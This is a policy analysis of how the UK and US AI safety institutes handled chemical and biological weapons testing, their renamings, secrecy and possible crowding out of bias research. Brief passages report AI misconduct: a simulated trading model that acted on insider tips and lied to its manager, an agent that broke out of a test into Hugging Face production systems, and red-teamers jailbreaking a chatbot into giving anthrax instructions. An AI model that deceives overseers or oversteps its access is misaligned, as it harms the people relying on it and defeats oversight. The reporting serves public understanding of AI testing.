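The ten laboratories are Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories. Their inclusion makes sense because the taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, cyber-attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as chemical and biological risks. The institute can therefore coordinate work on nuclear risks through TRAINS,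 even though the White House assigned testing for those risks to the Department of Energy.

The laboratories can contribute secure buildings, powerful computers and weapons scientists. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's two representatives on the national security taskforce brought other kinds of expertise (PNNL, 2024). Jessica Baweja was an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. A psychologist's expertise is relevant because uplift studies are experiments on people, and someone has to decide what the participants may use and how to tell whether the model helped them.

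NIST said that each member would contribute its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, but it did not describe a special role for the NIH. The NIH was the only initial member devoted to health research. Its scientists could probably judge whether a model's answer about a virus was correct, and whether researchers would need the same answer for harmless work. Weapons specialists might overlook that need and recommend restrictions that would obstruct medicine.

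The taskforce's planned work included new evaluation methods and benchmarks, joint assessments of national security risks, and red-teaming exercises. There is little public evidence of how much of this it has done. In May 2026, NIST added a note to its announcement saying that the membership had grown to more than ten agencies, but it did not name the new members or report any results. The taskforce doesn't appear to have published an assessment of chemical or biological risks under its own name. Its growth suggests that agencies find it worth attending, but isn't evidence that its tests have changed a model or a policy.

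### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say how many of them covered chemistry or biology, and too few results are public to tell whether chem-bio testing was a large part of the work.

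Developers often give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers measure knowledge that refusals would hide, and that would become available if someone found a jailbreak or stole the weights. But these tests exaggerate what an ordinary user could obtain, so testers also need to examine the protected version.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments by evaluators from across the government. TRAINS members can take part and regularly give feedback. Classified testing would let the institute ask questions too secret for its unclassified work. Testers can't safely type such questions into an ordinary chatbot, because the text would go to the company's computers, but a suitable government system could keep both the questions and the answers secret.

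It is unclear how classified testing works in practice. A company could supply a copy of its model's weights, but AI companies refused when the British government asked for theirs in 2023. They might be more willing to install a model on a secure system that they help to run. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements or any controls it expected to impose after the tests. NIST has announced that classified testing is permitted, but this does not confirm that a classified chem-bio test has taken place.

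### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a new organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will have £100 million from the government and commitments worth up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. By comparison, The New York Times puts the government's funding for the whole AI Security Institute at £360 million.

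The companies' share is in kind. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The credits will be valuable for research that uses these models heavily, but the lab cannot pay a virologist's salary with them. They probably also cost the companies less than their stated value, so adding the two sums together makes the budget look larger than it is.

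The AI Security Institute looks for dangers in models, while the AI Biosecurity Lab will use models as tools, for example to design a vaccine against a virus that has already appeared. The lab's work would be useful whether the outbreak came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an infected animal. The institute can succeed by finding a dangerous weakness before a model's release, but to succeed the lab will have to improve detection or treatment in the real world.

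The lab's approach has an important advantage over testing, because faster detection and better vaccines would still help after a dangerous open-weight model is released. The institute can warn the developer about such a model, but nobody can recall the copies after release. However, the lab's initial work covers only biological threats. A vaccine takes weeks or months to develop even at great speed, whereas a nerve agent can kill within minutes, so the lab is no substitute for testing whether models can help people make chemical weapons.

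The Cabinet Office says the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with its own scientific advisory committee. Dstl, the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency will be partners. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will collaborate on research. The lab will also work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies and inform the rules for AI-designed medicines.

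### Objections to the secrecy

The UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. The American institute has also become more secretive. In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations of advanced models (Miller, 2026, *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*), though the testing continued.

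Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios that asked the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings helped other researchers and strengthened the American AI industry. He also praised the institute's reports that had alerted businesses to security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

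Budd's argument is stronger for cyber than for weapons. When testers publish a software flaw, the software's maintainers can fix it, although attackers may exploit it first. Nobody can fix the chemistry that makes a nerve agent lethal, so a report that showed which model gave the best advice, or which question produced it, could help an attacker for years.

But a government can publish useful results without dangerous details. The UK institute disclosed how much AI had improved people's plans for recovering a virus, Transformer reported, without explaining how to recover one. In the United States, Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026, and NIST issued its draft guidance on uplift studies the following month. ABC News had reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Since these documents still came out, the restriction may apply mainly to findings about particular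 models.

The case for keeping test questions and successful answers secret is convincing. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many chem-bio tests an institute had run or how often a developer had fixed problems the testers found.

Some of the state's secret knowledge may also be losing its value. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving others capabilities once limited to state-sponsored programmes. If attackers can use new methods, the history of old weapons programmes will be a less reliable guide to what might stop them. Current intelligence about suspects would still be useful, as would the practical judgement of scientists who work with dangerous materials.

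### Dependence on the companies

Both institutes need AI companies' cooperation to test models before release, so their researchers might hesitate to criticise a company that could restrict their access. The New York Times reports that the UK institute also gets no information about how the leading models are trained. The AI Biosecurity Lab adds to the government's reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic, because these companies, whose models the institute tests, will supply much of the lab's computing.

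This does not appear to have made the British testers lenient. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. A New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts use an automated attack to make a chatbot give instructions for producing anthrax as a weapon. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. This cooperation lets the testers help improve models even though they cannot order changes.

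The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons, which may have stopped readers from trying the attack. But withholding the name also spared the company embarrassment and left its customers unable to compare its product with others. Secrecy that protects the public can also protect a developer, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether testers have withheld too much or too little.

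A legal right to test models would make the institutes less dependent on companies' goodwill, though testers would still need the companies' help to run an unreleased model properly. It would not make the testers independent of politicians, and they might still come under pressure to produce findings that suited the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports concerns about the American institute's independence after its officials were asked to report informally to the White House.

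### Closeness to defence users of AI

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, objected to the UK institute's partnership with Dstl. In a February 2025 statement on the UK institute's new name, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She also noted that major AI companies had recently announced plans to use their models in such work.

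Khlaaf objected that these models could themselves threaten national security. They have cyber vulnerabilities, and an adversary might extract sensitive information that a model was trained on. She argued that such problems are hard to fix, so a superficial evaluation could make a system appear ready for military use when it was not. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks, but wanted independent evaluations that were "insulated from industry partnerships".

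Her interpretation of the Dstl partnership goes further than the public evidence. Kyle described the joint work as an assessment of AI's dual-use scientific capabilities, not as a way to approve models for the armed forces. Involving Dstl also makes practical sense because few civilian organisations know as much about chemical and biological weapons. The institute belongs to a civilian part of government, so it can use Dstl's expertise without leaving the Ministry of Defence to judge the results alone.

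Even so, the concern about conflicting interests is reasonable. Dstl serves a ministry that may want to use the same models, and enthusiasm for using them could make officials less willing to dwell on their faults. The concern applies more strongly to the American arrangement, because TRAINS covers conventional military capabilities and includes the Pentagon office that promotes AI. NIST also said the May 2026 agreements would help the government understand international competition in AI, which is a different aim from preventing a chemical attack.

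Khlaaf's warning is most useful for showing what officials should not conclude from chem-bio testing. The tests examine whether a model could help someone make or use a weapon. They do not establish whether it would protect military secrets or give a commander reliable advice, and a model that refused every question about nerve agents could still leak classified information.

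## Safety and security: what the new names changed

In a speech on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in the UK institute's name and announced its work with Dstl. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department removed "Safety" from the American institute's name. Chem-bio testing stayed in both institutes' official descriptions of their work, but several other subjects did not.

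Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection from any harm, including accidents, and "security" to mean protection from people who intend harm. The two governments did not follow this distinction strictly, and they disagreed about what "security" included.

The British government had used "safety" to cover a wide range of harms. In February 2024 its AI Safety Institute planned to test safeguards and to test for misuse, effects on individuals and society, and the dangers of autonomous systems, which people might lose control of. Of these dangers, only misuse required a person with bad intentions.

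One of the demonstrations at the Bletchley summit showed why the institute treated loss of control separately. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The model knew that insider trading was illegal, and nobody had told it to break the law, but when the company seemed close to bankruptcy it acted on an insider tip 70% of the time. It often lied about this when its manager asked. The institute warned that a single simulated example could not show how often real systems would behave this way.

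Kyle used "security" to cover threats to the nation, threats from criminals, and loss of control. Loss of control fits awkwardly under an engineer's definition of security because the threat comes from the model itself. Kyle's usage did not cover unintended harm to ordinary users of ordinary products, such as harm from unfair advice.

### The British change

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign policy leaders. Days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Britain and the United States had refused to sign an agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

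In its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the new name was meant to reflect, followed by cyber-attacks and then crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also wrote that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said reports of such material online had quadrupled in a year. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights. Britain would share those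 results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

In the speech, Kyle listed loss of control third among the institute's subjects, after weapons and cyber-attacks, although people who read only the press release might have thought the government had dropped it, because the release did not mention it. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments had to avoid it no matter what. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, repeated the warning.

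Kyle gave several reasons for excluding bias and free speech. In Munich he said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not there to decide what counted as discrimination. In the letter he argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He added that other parts of his department were already addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

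This division of labour is reasonable, but as Kyle described the programmes, neither tested leading models before release. The UK institute had the companies' agreement to do such testing, and it had already designed a test for bias.

The argument about politicians is partly right. A scientist can measure how differently a model treats two people without taking a political position, but someone then has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Chem-bio testing also requires someone to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, but that judgement is less controversial because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should give a would-be poisoner as little help as possible.

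Kyle also had an economic reason for speaking of security. He told the Munich audience that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that the institute's tests were not a barrier to entering the market. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. A separate government unit negotiated the agreement, but the timing suited Kyle's argument that testing for serious dangers would help the economy grow.

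### Had the priorities always been the same?

The government described the change as a "reset" but also said that the institute's work would stay the same. In the press release, Kyle promised that this work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security "from the start". In his statement to Parliament, Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

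The institute's publications contradict the strongest version of this claim. Its February 2024 paper on its approach to evaluations had three case studies, on misuse, bias and autonomous systems. Staff had prepared the bias work for the Bletchley summit, so it dates from the institute's beginning.

In one part of the bias study, the researchers repeated an earlier experiment on image generators. They gave the same descriptions of people to a wider and newer range of models and took the first 12 images from each. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for a poor white person, some models mostly produced pictures of people who did not look white.

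The other part was a new test of careers advice. The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various academic interests, hobbies and personalities. They then varied the teenager's sex and the parents' jobs, which stood in for social class. The model played the teenager's friend, as some existing apps do, and recommended a career based on what it had learned during the friendship.

The AI Safety Institute reported these results for a teenager interested in French and history:

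| Parents | Model recommended diplomat | Model recommended historian |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 93% of the time | 4% of the time |
| Less affluent | 13% of the time | 74% of the time |

The teenager's interests were the same in both cases, so the 80-point difference in how often the model suggested diplomacy is strong evidence that it was responding to the parents' wealth. Many earlier tests of bias had no obvious consequences for anyone, so the researchers chose careers advice, which could raise or lower a teenager's earnings for decades if followed.

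The institute presented the French and history profile as an example, and it may have been one of the more striking ones. The paper does not name the model or give the average difference across profiles. The result shows that a model could give very different advice to rich and poor teenagers, but not how common the problem was.

The institute also wrote that it was expanding its tests of societal impacts under Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, who would have a team of engineers and social scientists. This plan suggests that the institute cared about more than security at the time.

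In the same statement, Kyle made a weaker version of his claim, writing that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This version is much easier to defend because biology and cyber-attacks had been priorities since the taskforce's first report, and its plans for societal research were moving away from bias towards how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. The institute still studies persuasion, so it did not abandon every subject once covered by "societal impacts".

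Freedom of speech was not one of the areas in the 2024 plan, so excluding it probably removed no work. Excluding bias did remove some, though little compared with the whole programme. The word "reset" therefore overstates how much the change of name redirected the institute's work, and "always" understates it.

### The American change

The American institute's early work also went beyond weapons. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recalls helping to set up the effort at NIST in 2023. More than 200 organisations joined a consortium whose members worked on child safety, biodefence and ways to tell where AI-generated content came from. Taylor thinks the consortium spread good practice through the industry. Taylor also believes the institute's own team should have worked alongside the companies' developers, but the small team lacked the money and access to do so.

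The new description of the institute's work came in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June. The department used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It called the replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and gave it six tasks. In brief, the institute would:

- develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards;
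- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security;
- assess American and rival countries' AI systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security weaknesses and hidden foreign influence in rivals' systems, including backdoors;
- coordinate testing with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
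- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Chemical and biological weapons fell under the second task, in which the institute would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not explain what made a risk demonstrable. If it meant that the harm had already happened, chemical and biological weapons were a poor example. More than a year later, the head of MI5 said that terrorists had not yet used AI to develop a biological weapon.

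The word makes more sense if it means that testers can demonstrate a dangerous ability in an experiment, but loss of control could also qualify by that standard. Apollo had demonstrated a version of it with a simulated trader in 2023, and real cases have followed. Taylor describes one from the summer of 2026, when a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet the institute's remit no longer named autonomous action by AI systems, which had been on President Biden's list.

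The institute could still study autonomy, because "such as" introduces examples, not a complete list. In the autumn of 2026, NIST announced that the institute had published key practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models. This may bring back some of the work on autonomy, though it doesn't restore autonomy to the remit.

Lutnick's explanation was mostly about regulation. He said people had for too long used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the same statement, he promised that commercial AI would remain secure by national security standards. The next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" and saw the announcement as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The two promises are compatible if Lutnick objected only to standards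 about what models say, but he gave no example of a standard he wanted to remove.

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the institute would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

This table compares what each government included before and after the changes. The American entries for the Biden period come from his National Security Memorandum and the institute's draft guidance on misuse.

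| Subject | UK, February 2024 | UK, February 2025 | US, under Biden | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Priority | Named first | Named | Named |
| Cyber-attacks | Priority | Named | Named | Named first |
| Loss of control or autonomous action | Included | Kept | Named | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Studied | Excluded | Testing allowed | Not named |
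| Child sexual abuse images | Not named | Added | Discussed in guidance | Not named |

The last row shows that the word "security" did not determine which subjects an institute would study, and ministers still had to decide what to include. British ministers treated AI-generated images of child abuse as a security problem and created a team to work on it. American officials used much the same word, but their list of tasks did not mention the subject, even though child safety had been one of the consortium's main interests.

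### Early doubts and changes of director

The American institute's survival was in doubt for a time. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute changed significantly at the start of President Trump's term, and that people expected it to shift from making AI safer to speeding up AI development.

Some of the institute's work continued regardless. In February 2025, a month after Trump took office, the institute and Scale AI announced the partnership that produced DualChem. FedScoop reports that it was a cooperative research agreement, a standard legal arrangement for joint research between a federal agency and a company. The partnership outlasted both American name changes. The institute also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for public comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

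Other documents suggest weapons testing had a lower profile than the remit implies. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the institute's five areas of focus as helping the American economy adopt AI, encouraging other countries to use American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five mentions chemical or biological weapons. Testing for them might come under secure deployment, but an official presenting it as the institute's main purpose would probably have named it.

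The institute then lost two directors in about three months. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly left in April 2026 after four days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, Quartz (2026) reported, and Arvind Raman, NIST's director since June, took charge temporarily.

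These departures probably disrupted the institute, since a new director needs time to win the confidence of companies and other agencies. The published remit did not change, and testing expanded between the departures. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came in May, when Fall was director. Axios described the agreements as part of a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

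That change favoured cyber testing more than work on weapons. The voluntary early-access scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026 applies only to "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that officials use a secret test of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

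Chem-bio capability does not bring a model into the White House's most prominent testing programme, so a model that was exceptionally good at chemistry but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it. The institute could still test such a model under its own agreement with the developer.

### The third American name

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the American institute's second renaming to Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which Trump expressed publicly in July 2025. The renaming had nothing to do with the institute's work. In September 2026, Trump opened a poll about alternatives on his social media site. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "super intelligence" from then on, and he issued his executive order within a week or so.

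NIST complied, and by the next day its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term. On the institute's page, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the six tasks. The sentence about demonstrable risks is otherwise the same as in June 2025. The only other noticeable edit to the tasks is that they now refer to NIST staff in general instead of naming its Information Technology Laboratory.

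The new vocabulary has spread unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intelligence that exceeds human abilities, so a newcomer could easily misunderstand what the institute does. It tests models that companies have already built, whether or not they fit that definition.

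### Why chemical and biological testing survived

Chem-bio testing survived a change of governing party in both the UK and the United States. A Conservative government founded the UK institute and a Labour minister renamed it, while a Democratic administration founded the US institute and a Republican one renamed it. At least three explanations are plausible: the evidence of danger had become stronger, hardly anyone in politics objected to the work, and defence and security agencies already had a stake in it.

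In Munich, Kyle cited the institute's findings that models could answer its chemistry and biology questions as well as people with doctorates, and that testers could defeat every model's safeguards. These results gave him a good reason to keep testing, because a government would look careless if it stopped looking for a danger just as its own scientists reported that models had become more capable.

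But the strength of the evidence does not explain why other subjects lost their place. The evidence of bias was more direct than the evidence about weapons, because the careers study measured harmful behavior, in the form of worse advice to a poorer teenager, while the chemistry and biology questions measured only knowledge. A minister could still reasonably put weapons first because an attack would be so severe, but that argument had been available since 2023.

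The political explanation better predicts what was dropped. Bias and the regulation of speech divide voters and parties, especially in the United States, where Lutnick described earlier policy as censorship, while stopping chatbots from explaining how to make nerve agents is not a partisan issue. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributed the survival of the institute's core mission to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. The organisation campaigns for this kind of oversight and so had an interest in presenting it as popular, but the institute's survival under Trump makes the claim credible.

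Politics explains less of the British decision. Kyle's department continued to fund work on bias elsewhere, so he was not trying to end it. He may have wanted the institute to avoid a subject that Washington disliked, because it depended on American companies and worked closely with the American government. The announcement came just after the Paris summit, which fits this interpretation. However, Kyle did not give this as a reason, and his stated wish for a clear division of work is also believable.

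The third explanation is that chem-bio testing had powerful partners inside government. In Britain, most of the subjects Kyle named had a security body behind them: Dstl for chemical and biological weapons, the National Cyber Security Centre for cyber-attacks, and the Home Office for crime. Bias had no equivalent. In the United States, the Commerce Department kept work with defence, energy and intelligence agencies as one of the institute's six tasks. A minister who removed weapons from the list of subjects would have had to explain the decision to colleagues responsible for dealing with that threat.

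It is hard to tell how much these partners influenced the decisions. Defence bodies may have protected chem-bio testing, or ministers may have strengthened the partnerships because they had already decided to keep the testing. Fall, for example, had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and run the Department of Energy's science office, then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk. This background suited an institute with close ties to defence, but Fall arrived ten months after Lutnick had settled the remit and so cannot have shaped it.

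All three explanations predict that work on chemical and biological weapons would survive, so its survival cannot show which one mattered most. Loss of control is a better test. The evidence for it in early 2025 came mainly from simulations, and no defence department had clear responsibility for it. Britain kept the subject and the United States removed it from the list, although officials in both countries could see much the same research. The difference therefore more likely reflects what each government's leaders were willing to take seriously. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning about models acting without human direction, while Lutnick wanted an institute that would stop holding innovators back.

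Political acceptability therefore best explains which subjects disappeared. The evidence and the defence partnerships probably did more than political acceptability to keep chemical and biological weapons on the list by name, when ministers could have referred vaguely to national security. However, listing a subject commits ministers to very little, so its presence on the list does not mean that the work kept its money or staff.

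## Did the focus crowd out other risks?

Critics of the UK institute complain that weapons testing crowded out other work, meaning that some other area received less than it would have if officials had not favoured chemical and biological risks. They have often confused this with a subject's removal from an official list. But a subject can lose money and staff while staying on the list, or be removed for reasons unrelated to money.

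### What the claim requires

Spending a small share of an institute's budget on social harms is not enough to prove that weapons testing crowded them out, because the whole budget might have been smaller without the concern about weapons. Fear of catastrophe helped persuade Rishi Sunak to create the UK's institute. Suppose an institute has a budget of 50 and spends 40 on weapons and 10 on social harms. An equal split of the same budget would give social harms 25. But without the fear of catastrophe, the budget might have been only 10, with 5 for social harms. On these invented figures, concern about weapons doubled the money for social harms while cutting their share from a half to a fifth.

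A focus on one risk can most obviously crowd out work on others by using up money and staff. A programmer who spends a week on a chemistry test cannot spend that week on a test of hiring advice.

Access to models is easier to share, since several teams can test the same model at once. But access is still limited if a company provides a model late or not at all. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, cited reports that three of the four main developers had not given the UK institute the early access it had asked for. An institute without early access has to choose which tests to run in the time it gets.

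Public attention can also run short. Ministers and journalists have time for only a few warnings, so one about a plague may draw attention from a less dramatic one about benefit claims.

Officials can change what "safety" means without moving any funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the term had no agreed definition, and argued that it should cover everything from single failures to harm across a whole society. If officials use it only for protection against attackers, an unfair hiring tool no longer counts as a safety problem, and nobody at a safety institute has to explain why they ignored it.

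### The critics' argument

No critic makes the whole argument alone. Assembled from several of them, it has five premises:

1. Ministers promised that the institute would cover social harms as well as extreme risks.
2. Its methods suit some risks better than others.
3. The risks it neglects are already hurting people.
4. No other public body has a clear plan to deal with them.
5. They would have received more if weapons had received less.

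When Sunak founded the institute, he said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

In May 2024, nine months before the change of name, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported on evaluation methods after talking to dozens of people who worked on them. It found that existing methods favoured some risks and were particularly poor at assessing effects on minority communities because, it said, safety depends on where and how people use a system. Testers can learn something useful by asking a model on its own about nerve agents, but to find out whether a hospital's AI assistant neglects some patients, they would also have to study the hospital.

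The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the UK institute to work with the regulators of particular industries. It also wanted Parliament to give the UK institute legal powers to block unsafe releases and to demand information from companies, including about their training data, energy and water use, and labour practices. None of this required the UK institute to stop testing for weapons, but it would have been expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

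Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, told The Independent in February 2025 that he was "deeply concerned" about the removal of bias from the institute's scope, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that more could turn the public against the technology.

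Those scandals are good evidence that automated decisions can do serious harm, but weaker evidence about this institute's focus. The best-known cases in Australia and the Netherlands concerned automated welfare decisions, and testing the latest chatbots would not have prevented them. A government worried about a repeat might do better to give more money to the bodies that oversee welfare offices.

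Other critics had different concerns. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethical considerations and was particularly worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had led the security firm Trail of Bits' early work with the taskforce. Khlaaf's objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* was about how well the government would examine AI for military use, and did not mention bias.

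In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, said ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in adopting the technology. Bhatti thought that would do more for progress than "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks. Birtwistle also thought the institute was too narrow, but the two wanted to widen it in different directions, and funding one proposal would have left less money for the other.

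None of these critics gives evidence for the fifth premise. They show that the institute neglected subjects they cared about, or that ministers had excluded those subjects, but not that chemical and biological testing was the reason.

### How the institute's defenders reply

Peter Kyle replied that other government programmes already dealt with bias. With the work divided that way, the government as a whole need not have done less about bias. But those programmes did not test unreleased models, so his reply does not hold for that work.

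A different reply is that very large harms should come first. In their account of the institute's first year, AISI's leaders defended their focus on the gravest risks as a responsibility of governments. On this view, other subjects did lose out, but the loss was worth it. That is a better answer to Birtwistle than claiming that nothing had changed. But it justifies only as much priority as the danger deserves, and it cannot justify dropping a cheap test of a smaller harm.

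The UK's AI Security Institute also lists research areas that fall outside any ordinary meaning of security. They include societal resilience, which covers risks from the wide use of AI in the economy and society, and human influence, which covers manipulation, persuasion and deception. Opinio Juris is therefore wrong about the UK institute when it argues that since the name changes both institutes "focus only on security risks".

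AISI has published results in these areas too. It reported that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that it had seen early signs of an emotional effect on users. It also found that models' success rate on tests of self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It found no evidence that models had tried to copy themselves spontaneously.

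This breadth is strong evidence that the focus on weapons did not displace everything else. It does not address the narrower complaint about bias, because a study of lonely people who talk to chatbots does not show whether a model gives worse careers advice to a poorer teenager.

### What became of the early work on social harms

The UK institute began with people who specialised in social harms. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced a partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern technology. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, were to join the Taskforce on secondment to help build "a range of social evaluations".

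The following month the Frontier AI Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, whom it described as an expert in evaluating social harms from frontier models. Computer Weekly reported that Chowdhury came from the non-profit Humane Intelligence and had earlier led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. The government's summary of the same progress report listed the fields of the taskforce's 11 partners as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI. It did not mention social harms, although the Collective Intelligence Project had been one of the first partners.

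Chowdhury's role ended quickly. In a February 2024 report, Hogarth wrote that the institute and Chowdhury had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that Chowdhury could concentrate on other projects. He did not give the other reasons. The departure is poor evidence that the institute had lost interest in social harms, though a critic might read it that way. The same report announced that David Krueger, who worked on AI alignment, was returning to academia. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, nevertheless remained one of the institute's largest interests.

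Chris Summerfield then took charge of the work on societal impacts, so it still had a senior leader. The change of leader may have mattered more than the change in numbers. Chowdhury specialised in examining the harm that AI systems do to society, whereas Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist. The institute's later research on people has mostly been about how models affect the individuals who talk to them, including studies of persuasion, flattery, political information and whether chatbots identify themselves as machines.

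The institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, were narrower than its earlier reporting. They covered cyber, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards, and had no section on society. That October the institute offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic" safety, meaning the resilience of the society in which people use AI. It named 20 recipients in April 2025, so the first round was worth at most £4 million. Some of the social research had moved from the institute to universities and other organisations.

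All this is consistent with either crowding out or a change of research interests. The institute has not published staff numbers for each team, which would help to distinguish the two.

### Counting posts, vacancies and money

The institute's public output gives a rough idea of what its staff kept working on. AISI listed 74 posts on its blog from January 2025 to 26 October 2026. Sorted by title and summary, they divide like this:

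| Main subject | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, misbehaving agents and human oversight | 7 | 11 |
| Cyber-attack and defence | 0 | 8 |
| Effects on people and society | 4 | 5 |
| Crime | 2 | 1 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards, testing methods, partnerships and other news | 20 | 14 |

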